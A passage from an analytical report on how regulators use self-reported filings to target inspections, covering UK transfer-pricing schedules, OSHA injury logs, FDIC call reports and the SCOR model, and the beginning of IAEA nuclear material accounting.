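Small and medium-sized companies outside the transfer-pricing rules generally have nothing to file, an exemption the UK government decided in November 2025 to keep. Companies can also leave out transactions whose pricing HMRC has agreed in an advance pricing agreement, or is considering in an application it has accepted in writing. The final rules add an exemption for transactions that HMRC has rated low-risk under an international programme in which several tax authorities review a group together. HMRC had hesitated over this exemption in June because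 a low-risk rating does not legally settle the price.

These exemptions save work on cases that HMRC would be unlikely to open anyway. But they also leave out transactions with agreed prices, which would have been among the most reliable examples of acceptable pricing for building a risk score. HMRC could still copy these transactions from its own files on the agreements, though this would take some labour.

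### Penalties

HMRC's June draft, *The International Controlled Transaction Reporting Regulations 2026* (2026), sets out the penalties. A company that failed to file would owe £300, then up to £60 for each further day once HMRC had notified it of the first penalty. If it still did not file, a tribunal could raise the daily amount to up to £1,000. An inaccurate schedule could cost up to £3,000, but only if the company knew or should have known about the mistake and did not tell HMRC. HMRC said it would be lenient about the first filings.

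Under these terms, a large company would find it expensive to refuse to file for long, since a year at the highest daily rate would cost £365,000. The penalty for a false schedule is much weaker. A company that hides £1 million of profit saves £250,000 at a 25% tax rate, more than 80 times the maximum penalty. The separate, larger penalties for a false tax return should worry it more, because the schedule has to be consistent with the analysis behind that return. The draft would also let HMRC order a company to hand over records to check the schedule, although HMRC had no specific plan to use a general order of this kind.

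### The cost of filing

The official impact note, HMRC's *International controlled transactions schedule (ICTS)* (2025), puts the cost to about 75,000 businesses at a one-off £6 million plus £2 million a year, or £80 each to set up the necessary systems and about £27 a year to gather the data. Either sum would hardly pay for an hour of a specialist's time. The averages would be more believable if most of the businesses fell below the thresholds, but even if only one in ten had to file, each would have £800 to prepare and £267 a year after that, for a return that involves accounts, pricing policies and often several computer systems.

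Accountants objected to the burden before and after HMRC simplified the design. In *The International Controlled Transactions Schedule ICTS* (2026), its response to the June consultation, the accounting firm Saffery argued that the schedule was becoming a summary of the local file instead of the broader list of international dealings that businesses had expected. The firm predicted higher costs and said many companies would need specialist help.

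HMRC had already accepted part of this criticism. Its *Transfer Pricing Forum* (2026), the minutes of a February meeting with businesses and advisers, records that HMRC was looking for ways to reduce the burden and wanted to balance the value of the information against the cost. In June it responded by matching the schedule more closely to the local file, so that companies could reuse work they had already done. It also offered to consider letting them leave out of the local file any data already in the schedule.

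That is a good answer for the largest groups, which already have a local file. It is a much weaker one for a medium-large company below the €750 million threshold, which must keep records to support its tax return but doesn't have to write a local file. Such a company may have to commission much of the analysis for the first time to complete a form built around the local file. Saffery's objection and the comparison with Chile are both strongest for these companies, although British companies already have many advisers to choose from and probably use more of the available tax planning than Chilean ones.

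### Revenue before the first filing

The government expects the schedule to raise £875 million over five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, certified the figures.

| Tax year | Forecast revenue | What companies will have filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | £25m | Nothing |
| 2027–28 | £105m | Nothing |
| 2028–29 | £150m | The first schedules, from September 2028 |
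| 2029–30 | £245m | Schedules for most companies' first year, and some for their second |
| 2030–31 | £350m | Several years of schedules |

HMRC will accept the first schedules from 1 September 2028. A company whose accounting year is the calendar year has until 31 December 2028 to report on 2027. But the forecast includes £130 million, about 15% of the total, by the end of March 2028. Better case selection cannot produce this money, because HMRC will not have any schedules by then. It can hardly produce much of the £150 million for 2028–29 either, since HMRC says that transfer-pricing enquiries can take considerable time.

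The early revenue must therefore come mainly from companies that change their prices because they know they will have to report them. The largest British companies pay corporation tax in instalments during the accounting year, so one that stopped overpaying a foreign affiliate in January 2027 could pay more tax by March. For this to happen, companies would have to believe that HMRC would notice prices it now misses and could successfully challenge them. They would also have to respond by reporting more profit in Britain, rather than by improving their documents or reorganising their payments as companies in Chile did.

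The assumption has some support, since large groups' effective tax rates rose after country-by-country reporting began, even though the reports alone cannot justify a tax bill. But the groups with the most profit to shift already file those reports and keep local files, so HMRC learns less about them from the schedule than it did from the first reports. At a 25% tax rate, the forecast requires about £1.4 billion of additional taxable profit a year by 2030–31. The Chilean study found no significant increase in tax from a reform that introduced a form, added auditors and changed the burden of proof.

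Later revenue depends more on staff. HMRC expects to spend £6 million on computer systems, but in June 2026 it was still assessing how many staff it would need. The schedule could save some staff time, because HMRC intends to open fewer enquiries into low-risk businesses and finish other enquiries sooner.

HMRC plans to evaluate the schedule together with other international tax reforms, including changes to transfer-pricing law. It would then be as hard as in Chile to tell which change had worked. A small number of random enquiries would at least show how well HMRC's software selects cases.

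## Workplace injury logs and US safety inspections

Workplace injuries should be easier to report accurately than the prices a multinational sets between its own subsidiaries, because a fair price for a patent is partly a matter of opinion and a lost finger is not. However, employers keep the injury logs themselves, and a log with many entries can lead to an inspection.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million American workplaces but can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Many visits follow accidents or complaints. Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA's main programme for choosing individual non-construction workplaces in advance, relies on employers' own injury figures.

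### From a log to a list

Employers record each work-related injury or illness in a log, Form 300, and total the year's cases on a summary, Form 300A. Workplaces with at least 250 employees generally have to send OSHA the summary every year, as do those with 20 to 249 employees in certain industries.

OSHA uses the summary to calculate a rate of serious cases, those in which a worker had to take days off, do restricted work or transfer to another job:

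Rate = serious cases × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is roughly the number of serious cases per 100 full-time workers. A furniture factory with 14 serious cases and 280,000 hours worked has a rate of 10. In 2021, the average rate was 1.7 for private employers and 4.6 for warehouses.

The rate is unreliable for small workplaces. In a workshop with 20 full-time employees, the staff together work about 40,000 hours a year, so one serious case gives the workshop a rate of 5 and two give it a rate of 10.

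OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) contains the current rules. The directive took effect on 20 May 2025 and expires after two years unless OSHA replaces it. It differs from the 2023 version mainly in using more recent injury figures. Four groups of workplaces go on the inspection list.

| Group | How OSHA chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High rate | 2023 rate above a cut-off, with separate cut-offs for manufacturing and other industries | To inspect where injuries are most frequent |
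| Rising rate | 2022 rate at least twice the private-sector average, and increases every year from 2021 to 2023 | To find workplaces that are becoming more dangerous |
| Low rate | Random sample of workplaces with low 2023 rates | To check whether employers' figures are accurate |
| Non-filers | Random sample of workplaces that did not send the required 2023 summary | To stop employers from avoiding inspection by not filing |

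Each local office decides how many workplaces it can inspect, usually between 5 and 50, and software randomly draws that number from the office's list. The office must open inspections at all of them before starting another batch. It removes workplaces that had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months, unless they are in OSHA's programme for severe violators.

Inspectors read three years of injury logs and incident reports, then walk through the workplace, focusing on the areas where people got hurt. They therefore check both the records and the conditions those records are supposed to reflect.

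OSHA carried out 652 of these inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. They found violations more often than its other planned inspections outside construction, and found more violations per visit, but about the same number of serious ones. OSHA considers this evidence that the programme works. But the other inspections were not random either, so the comparison does not show how much better the programme is than random selection at finding violations. The published results also combine all four groups.

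The list is also short. *COVID-19* (2023), a Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audit of OSHA's response to warehouse injuries, reports that OSHA had kept the list at around 4,000 workplaces since 2000, although about 515,000 had to file by 2020. Inspectors visited 819 of the 3,016 workplaces on the list that took effect in 2018, and 435 of the 3,900 on the next one.

The auditors also criticised the random draw for giving high-rate workplaces no priority over the other groups. They recommended setting a target number of inspections for each group. OSHA replied that the auditors had misunderstood the programme's purpose and legal constraints.

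### What the random draw revealed

The random draw also allowed researchers to measure what inspections achieve, although it was not planned for that purpose. From 1999 to 2014, an earlier version of the programme put about 3,500 workplaces a year on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest injury rates on a secondary list. Offices that could not visit every workplace on a list used software to choose some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared what happened later at the workplaces the software chose with what happened at those it passed over.

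Their sample came from the lists for 2001 to 2010 in the 29 states that OSHA regulates directly. It contained 16,141 cases, each one a workplace on one year's list. The software had assigned 6,977 of these cases to inspection and had not assigned the other 9,164. More than half of all the cases were manufacturers, and the rest included warehouses, wholesalers and nursing homes.

Over the year of assignment and the next four, the assigned workplaces had about 3.8% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. That understates the effect of an inspection, because by the end of the period inspectors had visited 78% of the assigned workplaces and 28% of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 such injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

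The estimate is imprecise because the standard error of the difference between the two groups is nearly half the difference itself. The true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. But the same researchers had earlier found a 9.4% fall in injury rates in a study of random inspections in California, as they explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). Two similar results from separate random draws are unlikely to be a coincidence.

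The benefits also look large relative to the cost to the government. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of an injury that keeps someone off work at about $53,500, so preventing 2.4 of them is worth about $128,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The $3,400 excludes what employers spent on removing hazards, which could be much more.

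A more serious problem is that employers reported the injuries themselves. An inspection might scare an employer into recording injuries more fully, which would hide some of the improvement. It might also teach an employer to record fewer injuries, which would make safety seem to improve when it hadn't. Excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records raised the estimated effect of assignment slightly, from about 3.5% to 4%. This eases the concern about fuller records, but it can't rule out that some employers learned to hide injuries without getting caught.

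The threat of an inspection, by contrast, had no detectable effect. Workplaces with reported injury rates just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. Reported rates did not cluster just under the cut-offs, whereas Italian firms' declared revenue clustered heavily at the threshold that exempted them from audits.

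The likely reason is that Italian firms knew their threshold before they filed, whereas OSHA's cut-offs changed in most years and applied to injury rates from two years earlier. Employers learned they were on OSHA's list only when an inspector arrived, so it was hard for them to respond beforehand. If the programme prevents injuries mainly at the workplaces inspectors visit, choosing the right workplaces matters even more than choosing whom to audit in taxation, where a few audits can influence many people who are never audited.

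### Risk and benefit

The benefit of an inspection is the number of injuries it is expected to prevent. Suppose a foundry is expected to have 20 serious injuries next year without an inspection, and an inspection would prevent 5% of them. A bakery is expected to have 12, and an inspection would prevent 25%. Inspecting the bakery would prevent three injuries, compared with one at the foundry, even though the foundry is more dangerous.

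A high past rate can be a poor guide to this benefit. The workplace may have had an unlucky year, especially if it is small, or its managers may have fixed the problem since. The 2025 directive selects workplaces using injury data from 2023, which will be more than three years old by the time the directive expires. Other managers may pay a fine and change little.

Inspectors may also have no specific rule to enforce. Overexertion and similar strains accounted for 47% of warehouse injuries in government statistics for 2016 to 2020. Congress repealed OSHA's standard on such injuries in 2001, and OSHA is barred from reissuing it in substantially the same form. OSHA has still cited some warehouses over these hazards, but inspectors probably have a harder time reducing a high rate of back injuries than a high rate of injuries from unguarded machines.

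Using a rate also favours small workplaces over large ones. A workplace with 50 full-time employees and a rate of 12 has 6 serious cases a year, so a 9% reduction prevents about one case every two years. One with 1,000 employees and a rate of 5 has 50 cases a year, so the same reduction prevents 4.5 a year.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. One model predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. Another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent, by comparing injuries at similar workplaces that had and had not been inspected. Both models used past injuries, industry, size, location, earlier inspections, complaints and a score for how promptly the business paid its bills. The researchers built the models on half of the random sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this with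 250 different splits.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by choosing those with the most predicted injuries. In The Regulatory Review, they put the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth nearly $1 billion.

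Predicting injuries works almost as well as predicting the benefit of an inspection, because a workplace with many injuries has more to prevent and injuries are easier to predict. Researchers can check a forecast for an uninspected workplace against the injuries it later reports, but they can never observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

In a separate test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, assignment to inspection prevented about 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at workplaces with the highest predicted injuries and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the highest predicted benefit. The margins of error are too wide to show which method is better. An agency could reasonably start by targeting predicted injuries, the simpler method, especially if it has never inspected at random. Random inspections provide the best evidence of both the benefit of inspection and the base rate.

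These gains are simulated, and OSHA would have to explain to employers why an opaque model had selected them for inspection. In March 2026 the agency's head, David Keeling, described plans to use AI and predictive analytics to address serious injuries and deaths, according to Chemical Processing's *OSHA Launches Initiative to Expand Compliance Assistance for Employers*.

OSHA would first need better data. In September 2026 the inspector general warned it about nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers that Congress may have barred it from inspecting. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files and attributed 23 to coding errors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). A model trained on these records would learn the errors. It would also tend to rate employers as safe if they hid their injuries.

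### Workplaces that send nothing

Most workplaces required to file injury summaries in the late 2010s did not. GAO estimated that OSHA received summaries for only 35% of the workplaces required to send them for 2016 and 46% for 2018. The Office of Inspector General put the average share of non-filers from 2016 to 2020 at 59%, a figure it was still using in November 2026.

These are estimates, because OSHA cannot tell whether a particular workplace has to file. Its staff used to check the list of suspected non-filers by hand, which made the evidence strong enough to issue citations without a visit. The agency stopped when it introduced electronic filing in 2014, because the checks took too much work. It also has little time to issue citations, because it must do so within six months of a violation and its reminder postcards go out three or four months after the March deadline.

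In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed. It sent postcards to about 27,000 of them, according to GAO, and over nearly two years it cited 255 employers for failing to report. It has since tripled the number of postcards and raised citations from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, which is still very few compared with the number of employers it had identified. GAO found that these steps led more workplaces to file.

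Some of the workplaces missing from the injury data are large. From late 2016 to 2021, OSHA and its state partners inspected 67 Amazon sites classified as online retailers, each with 250 to 5,800 employees. The Office of Inspector General found that none of them had submitted injury figures.

### Injuries missing from the log

An injury reaches OSHA only if the worker tells the employer, the employer logs it, and the summary matches the log. Conclusions about the accuracy of the figures vary with the step a study checks.

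The last step seems fairly reliable. OSHA's audits in the years of the Johnson study compared filings with employers' logs and found little misreporting. A comparison with workers' compensation claims in 2003, which Johnson and colleagues cite, found differences but no systematic underreporting. Older studies found more problems with the logs. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) describes two studies in which about 23% of the workplaces visited had recorded too few injuries and illnesses, and another in which about half of 40 chemical employers had incomplete logs.

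Workers may also choose not to report injuries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed 1,187 health practitioners who treat workers. Two-thirds had seen workers afraid of being disciplined for reporting an injury, and 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play injuries down. These figures show that the pressure was common, but they don't measure how many injuries went unrecorded. Hearing loss and carpal tunnel syndrome, which develop slowly, are easier to leave out of the logs than amputations.

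OSHA's audits were poorly suited to finding injuries that workers had never reported. Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy* explains that OSHA conducted them about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. As of 2023, OSHA had not audited the figures on its own initiative since 2009.

The inspector general's auditors found suspicious filings just by sorting them. In the fiscal 2020 data, 195 warehouses and online retailers with between 100 and 1,935 employees reported no injuries or illnesses. At the average warehouse rate for that year, a site with 100 full-time workers would have about five cases, with less than a 1% chance of having none. Some of the 195 may really have been safe, or been mostly offices, but they are obvious candidates for a check.

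The Bureau of Labor Statistics, another part of the Labor Department, surveys about 200,000 employers on injuries every year. It promises them confidentiality, so OSHA cannot see which workplace reported what. Even if OSHA could, the survey would not be an independent check on employers' logs, because it relies on those same logs. Workers' compensation claims would make a better cross-check, since an injured worker has a financial reason to file one.

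### The cost of an honest log

An employer with many injuries can reduce its chance of a targeted inspection by recording fewer of them or by not filing. OSHA inspected about 11% of the workplaces on the targeting list that ran from late 2020 to 2022. By contrast, it inspected an average of 379 out of 239,886 suspected non-filers, or 0.16%.

The non-filer group is meant to remove this advantage, but it is far too small. If half of the 3,900 workplaces on that list had been non-filers and inspectors had visited 11% of them, they would have inspected about 215 of some 240,000 suspected non-filers, or fewer than one in 1,000. A high-rate workplace that filed honestly and made the list had a one-in-nine chance of inspection. Giving suspected non-filers the same chance would have taken more than 26,000 inspections. It would be cheaper to establish which workplaces have to file and send citations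 by post, as OSHA once did. Some visits to suspected non-filers are also wasted, because the inspector has to leave if the employer can show that it filed or was exempt.

The low-rate group is better designed because an employer that reports few injuries can't be sure of avoiding an inspection. These inspections are best at catching an employer whose summary leaves out cases that are in its log. If the log omits them too, the two documents match, and the inspector has to learn of the injuries from workers or notice the hazards that caused them. Most visits in a random sample also go to workplaces that really are safe. OSHA could find more false reports by concentrating on workplaces that report far fewer injuries than their industry and size would suggest, while keeping some random visits to measure how common false reports are.

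The lack of clustering below the old cut-offs suggests that employers were not adjusting their figures to stay just under them. It provides little evidence about employers that left out most of their injuries or never filed, because neither group would appear near the cut-offs.

Even honest logs would not identify every dangerous workplace. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform pointed out that if OSHA selects firms by injury rate alone, it will inspect many that comply fully with the rules and miss some whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. For example, a chemical plant with a faulty pressure valve can report no injuries for years before an explosion.

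## Bank call reports and on-site examinations

A bank can report healthy figures for years while it makes loans that borrowers will never repay. American supervisors guard against this by visiting every bank, whatever its filings show.

Every bank files a balance sheet and income statement, known as the call report, each quarter. The filing dates from 1869, when Congress authorised a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, to "call" for statements of condition from national banks several times a year. The law also requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks that are well managed and well capitalised.

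Examiners rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known by the initials CAMELS. Supervisors added sensitivity to market risk in 1997, so earlier research refers to CAMEL ratings. The overall rating runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure. A bank rated 3 or worse gets more frequent examinations, pays more for deposit insurance and may face limits on its business.

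A bank can't avoid an on-site examination by filing a good call report, but a bad report can lead to an earlier one. Call reports also affect what examiners look at. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many banks. Its planning guide, *Risk Scoping Activities* (2025), lists call reports and off-site monitoring reports among the documents to review.

### Twelve ratios and a flag

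The FDIC's main statistical model is the Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating (SCOR), adopted in 1999. The FDIC uses it to identify banks rated 1 or 2 that examiners are likely to downgrade to 3 or worse. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) describes how it works.

SCOR uses 12 figures from the call report, each as a percentage of the bank's assets. Six measure existing or possible loan problems: loans 30 to 89 days overdue, loans at least 90 days overdue, loans on which the bank no longer counts unpaid interest as income, foreclosed property, loans written off, and the past year's provisions for losses. The others are equity, loan-loss reserves, pre-tax income, volatile funding, liquid assets, and loans plus long-term securities. Every quarter, the FDIC compares the ratings examiners gave over the past year with the same banks' ratios a year earlier,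 and applies the relationship to the latest filings.

The output is a probability for each rating. In Collier and colleagues' hypothetical example, a bank has a 3.2% chance of a rating of 1, 55.0% of a 2, 36.5% of a 3, 4.9% of a 4 and 0.4% of a 5. If the bank is currently rated 1 or 2, its chance of a downgrade to 3 or worse is 41.8%, the sum of the last three probabilities.

The FDIC at first flagged any bank with at least a 30% chance of a rating downgrade, but this produced too many reviews when the economy weakened. The cut-off was 35% in 2003 and 50% by 2019. It therefore depends partly on how many reviews the staff can handle.

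A flagged bank goes to a case manager, who typically reads its ratios, last examination report and correspondence, and contacts its managers or main supervisor. The case manager can recommend an early examination or a shorter visit, or leave the schedule unchanged. *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019), an evaluation by the FDIC's inspector general, gives the timetable. Figures for 31 March become available by 31 May, a manager approves the review by 15 July, and any visit should begin by 15 September.

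SCOR also shows which ratios caused a poor score by comparing the bank with a typical 2-rated one. In the hypothetical example, low income accounts for 29% of the difference and loans that no longer accrue interest for 28%, while the bank's high equity improves its score. An examiner would probably start with the loans.

### Downgrades the model missed

Because examiners visit every bank, the FDIC can count the downgrades its model, SCOR, failed to predict. A tax authority would need random audits to count the cases its own model missed. Collier and colleagues tested SCOR on examinations held four to six months after a call report. The table combines their yearly figures.

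| Year of call report | 1986–1992 | 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 51,587 | 74,918 |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 5,045 (9.8%) | 2,117 (2.8%) |
| Banks flagged | 7,255 | 1,367 |
| Flagged banks that examiners downgraded | 2,858 | 338 |
| Hit rate | 39% | 25% |
| Lift | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Share of downgrades flagged in advance | 57% | 16% |

The lift more than doubled, but the share of downgrades the model caught fell from over half to one in six. In the earlier period, many banks had financial problems that showed in their ratios. In the prosperous years that followed, examiners more often downgraded banks for careless lending standards or weak internal controls, which may not affect the ratios until loans go bad.

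These tests used past data, mostly from before the FDIC adopted the model, and its staff may have known about some of the missed banks from other sources. But the off-site programme was still missing banks years later. The FDIC's inspector general counted 150 banks that the programme had not identified before examiners downgraded them between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017. The inspector general also found that when the programme did identify a concern, the FDIC changed its supervision promptly and effectively.

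A model like SCOR also depends on honest filings. BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, two of the more spectacular bank failures in the years before 2003, had substantially misstated their condition, and SCOR gave extremely good ratings to both. Examiners uncovered the fraud at both banks.

### How long an examination rating stays useful

An examiner sees loan files and internal controls that a call report leaves out, but the resulting rating goes out of date between visits. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) measured how quickly ratings become less informative. They built a model from seven call-report ratios and fitted it to bank failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They then applied it to figures for the end of 1987 and compared its predictions for the next two years with the examination ratings available at that date.

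Of the 9,880 banks in the sample, 244 failed. The table shows what share of the failures each method placed among its riskiest 10% of banks.

| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
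| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Examiners' ratings up to two quarters old did as well as the call-report model at predicting failures, but older ratings did clearly worse. In the full sample, a list of the riskiest 10% would contain 988 banks. The model's list would have included about 215 of the 244 banks that failed, and the examiners' list about 181.

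Cole and Gunther's published article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), similarly concluded that the information in a rating deteriorates noticeably starting in the second or third quarter after examiners assign it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the examiners. Their ratings have only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to rank banks within each grade by the average of their component ratings, though examiners do not intend that average as a ranking. Examiners are also not trying to predict failure. If a poor rating leads supervisors to step in and save a bank, the test counts that rating as a false alarm.

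A rating can add information to a fresh filing even when it is the less accurate of the two. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), as described in the San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, found that confidential information from a past examination helped assess a bank for between one and a half and three years, even when its current public data were known. This supports using ratings and filings together, with the model used to detect changes between examinations.

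### Losses restated after a visit

The model's good results also depended partly on the examiners. When a bank expects some borrowers to default, it must make a provision, an expense that reduces its profit. Managers estimate the amount, and a bank with many bad loans can make its profit and capital look better by setting it too low. Checking the estimate is one of an examiner's most important tasks.

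In *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, Gunther and Moore (2002) compared the first released versions of 25,514 year-end call reports for 1996 to 1998 with the versions as of May 2000. Among banks that examiners visited in the first quarter after the year-end, 6.3% had revised their capital downward, compared with 2.8% of banks with no examination that year and 18.2% of banks that examiners downgraded in the first quarter.

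Weak banks tend to get earlier visits and might have corrected their figures anyway. Gunther and Moore therefore used the legal examination cycle to isolate the effect of a visit. The number of quarters left before a bank's next examination is due affects when examiners arrive, but there is little reason for it to affect restatements otherwise. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward revision to provisions by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year. Among banks without an examination, 0.7% made such a revision.

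The corrections were rare but large. In the 336 reports with higher provisions, average provisions rose from 0.61% of assets to 1.20%, and average profit fell from 0.67% to 0.20%. At a bank with $500 million in assets, profit would fall from about $3.4 million to $1 million. Examinations also led to such revisions at banks rated 1 or 2, where supervisors rely most on the filings between visits.

These figures probably understate how much examiners correct, because a bank can often record a newly discovered loss in its next call report instead of restating an old one. The figures also come from calm years for banks. Gunther and Moore expect more underreporting in a downturn, when troubled banks would leave examiners less time for routine visits.

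Cole and Gunther acknowledge that their model used filings that examiners had recently corrected at many banks. Without visits, the filings would probably get worse, so the model's accuracy is not evidence that supervisors could stop visiting banks and rely on the model.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that had about $209 billion in assets and lent to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Its call reports contained the main warning signs, and its supervisors had noticed several of them.

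The bank's assets had roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it had put much of the new money into long-term bonds at low interest rates. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of the loss did not reduce its reported profit or equity. But banks must also give the market value of these bonds in their call reports. By the end of September 2022, the market value was about $16 billion below cost, a difference roughly equal to the bank's entire equity. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers who doubted the bank had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

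A model like SCOR would probably have missed the danger, because the bank was profitable, had few bad loans, and none of the 12 inputs that Collier and colleagues list measures losses on bonds held at cost. In Cole and Gunther's model, the bank's large bond holdings would have counted as a sign of safety. The data were adequate for finding this risk with a suitable screen. According to the FDIC OIG, the FDIC had screens better suited to the problem, including one that simulated a sudden rise in interest rates and one that picked out banks whose assets had grown by more than 15% in a quarter.

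Supervisors' slow response to the problems at Silicon Valley Bank was a separate failure. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate in March 2023 that supervisors had issued six findings about the bank's liquidity management near the end of 2021. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022, discussed their concerns about interest-rate risk with its executives that October and issued a formal finding on it in November. The Fed concluded in its April 2023 review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not acted quickly enough to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

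An earlier flag would have helped with the first problem but not much with the second, since a dedicated team was already supervising the bank. Even a quick response to a filing can come too late in a bank run. Under the FDIC's timetable for off-site reviews, a visit prompted by figures for 30 September 2022 could have begun as late as 15 March 2023, five days after the bank failed.

### Longer gaps between visits

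Since 2025 the agencies have reduced how often they examine many banks. In September 2026, following a new housing law, they raised the asset limit for the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion. They kept off-site monitoring between visits (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for the longer cycle (Perera, *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*, 2026). To qualify, banks that the Fed supervises directly must, among other conditions, have management and overall ratings of 1 or 2 and no outstanding formal enforcement order. The Fed can still visit sooner if a bank deteriorates (Sheppard, *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion*, 2026).

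If visits are evenly spaced, a bank's rating is more than six months old half of the time on a 12-month cycle and two-thirds of the time on an 18-month cycle. Supervisors on the longer cycle will therefore rely more on filings, even though examiners will check those filings less often. The added risk is probably modest for well-rated banks. Hirtle and Lopez found that examination findings stay useful for at least 18 months, and Gunther and Moore found no convincing evidence that longer gaps before examinations made restatements more likely. But their data came from calm years, and few of the banks should have gone more than 18 months without a visit.

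Other changes give examiners more discretion. Since January 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has no longer set examination requirements for community banks beyond those in law, according to American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks*. Examiners now decide how often and how extensively to examine each bank based on its size, complexity and risk, as long as they meet the legal minimum. The FDIC has also made consumer-protection examinations, which are separate from those that produce CAMELS ratings, less frequent for most of its banks. The interval is now generally 24 to 36, 54 to 66 or 66 to 78 months, depending on the bank's size, according to regreport.info's *FDIC reduces consumer compliance exam, CRA eval frequency for most* (2025).

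The agencies are also changing what examiners focus on. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) tells staff to put a bank's material financial risks first. OCC (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC that gives financial risks priority over concerns about policies, processes and documentation. Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for this approach, since its largest risk was financial and its supervisors did not issue a formal finding on it until four months before the bank failed. SCOR's record is a reason for caution, because the model missed most downgrades in the years when examiners more often found poor policies and weak controls. If examiners look less at policies and controls, their visits will add less to what the call reports already show.

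## Declarations under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

International weapons inspectors can enter only countries that have agreed by treaty to admit them, whereas a bank supervisor can enter any bank it oversees and ask for any loan file. The inspectors spend most of their time at sites those countries have declared, which they have good methods for checking. They have much more trouble finding undeclared sites.

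### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country starts by declaring all its nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and the design of the facilities that hold it. It then reports every change, such as a shipment or receipt, and periodically files a full count of what each facility holds.

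The figures have to balance. If a fuel factory starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 600 kg, it should end with 1,900 kg. If its staff measure only 1,897 kg, the missing 3 kg may be measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors would not worry much about the gap if the factory's measurements are normally accurate to within 5 kg, but would want an explanation if the measurements are normally accurate to within 0.5 kg.

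Inspectors compare the country's declarations with the operator's books, and the books with the material itself. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. If seals and cameras show that nobody has opened a store since the last visit, inspectors don't need to remeasure everything in it. The IAEA also compares one country's declared exports with another's declared imports, much as the IRS compares wages on two forms.

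In 2024 the agency's inspectors went to more than 1,300 facilities and completed over 3,000 inspections there (IAEA 2025). That is an average of about two inspections per facility, so choosing what to measure during a visit is usually harder than choosing which facilities to visit.

### How many items to measure

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each declared to contain 0.8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. To obtain that much, the country would have to empty 10 cans, perhaps refilling them with something of the same weight. Inspectors want to know how many cans they must measure to have a good chance of finding at least one of the 10.

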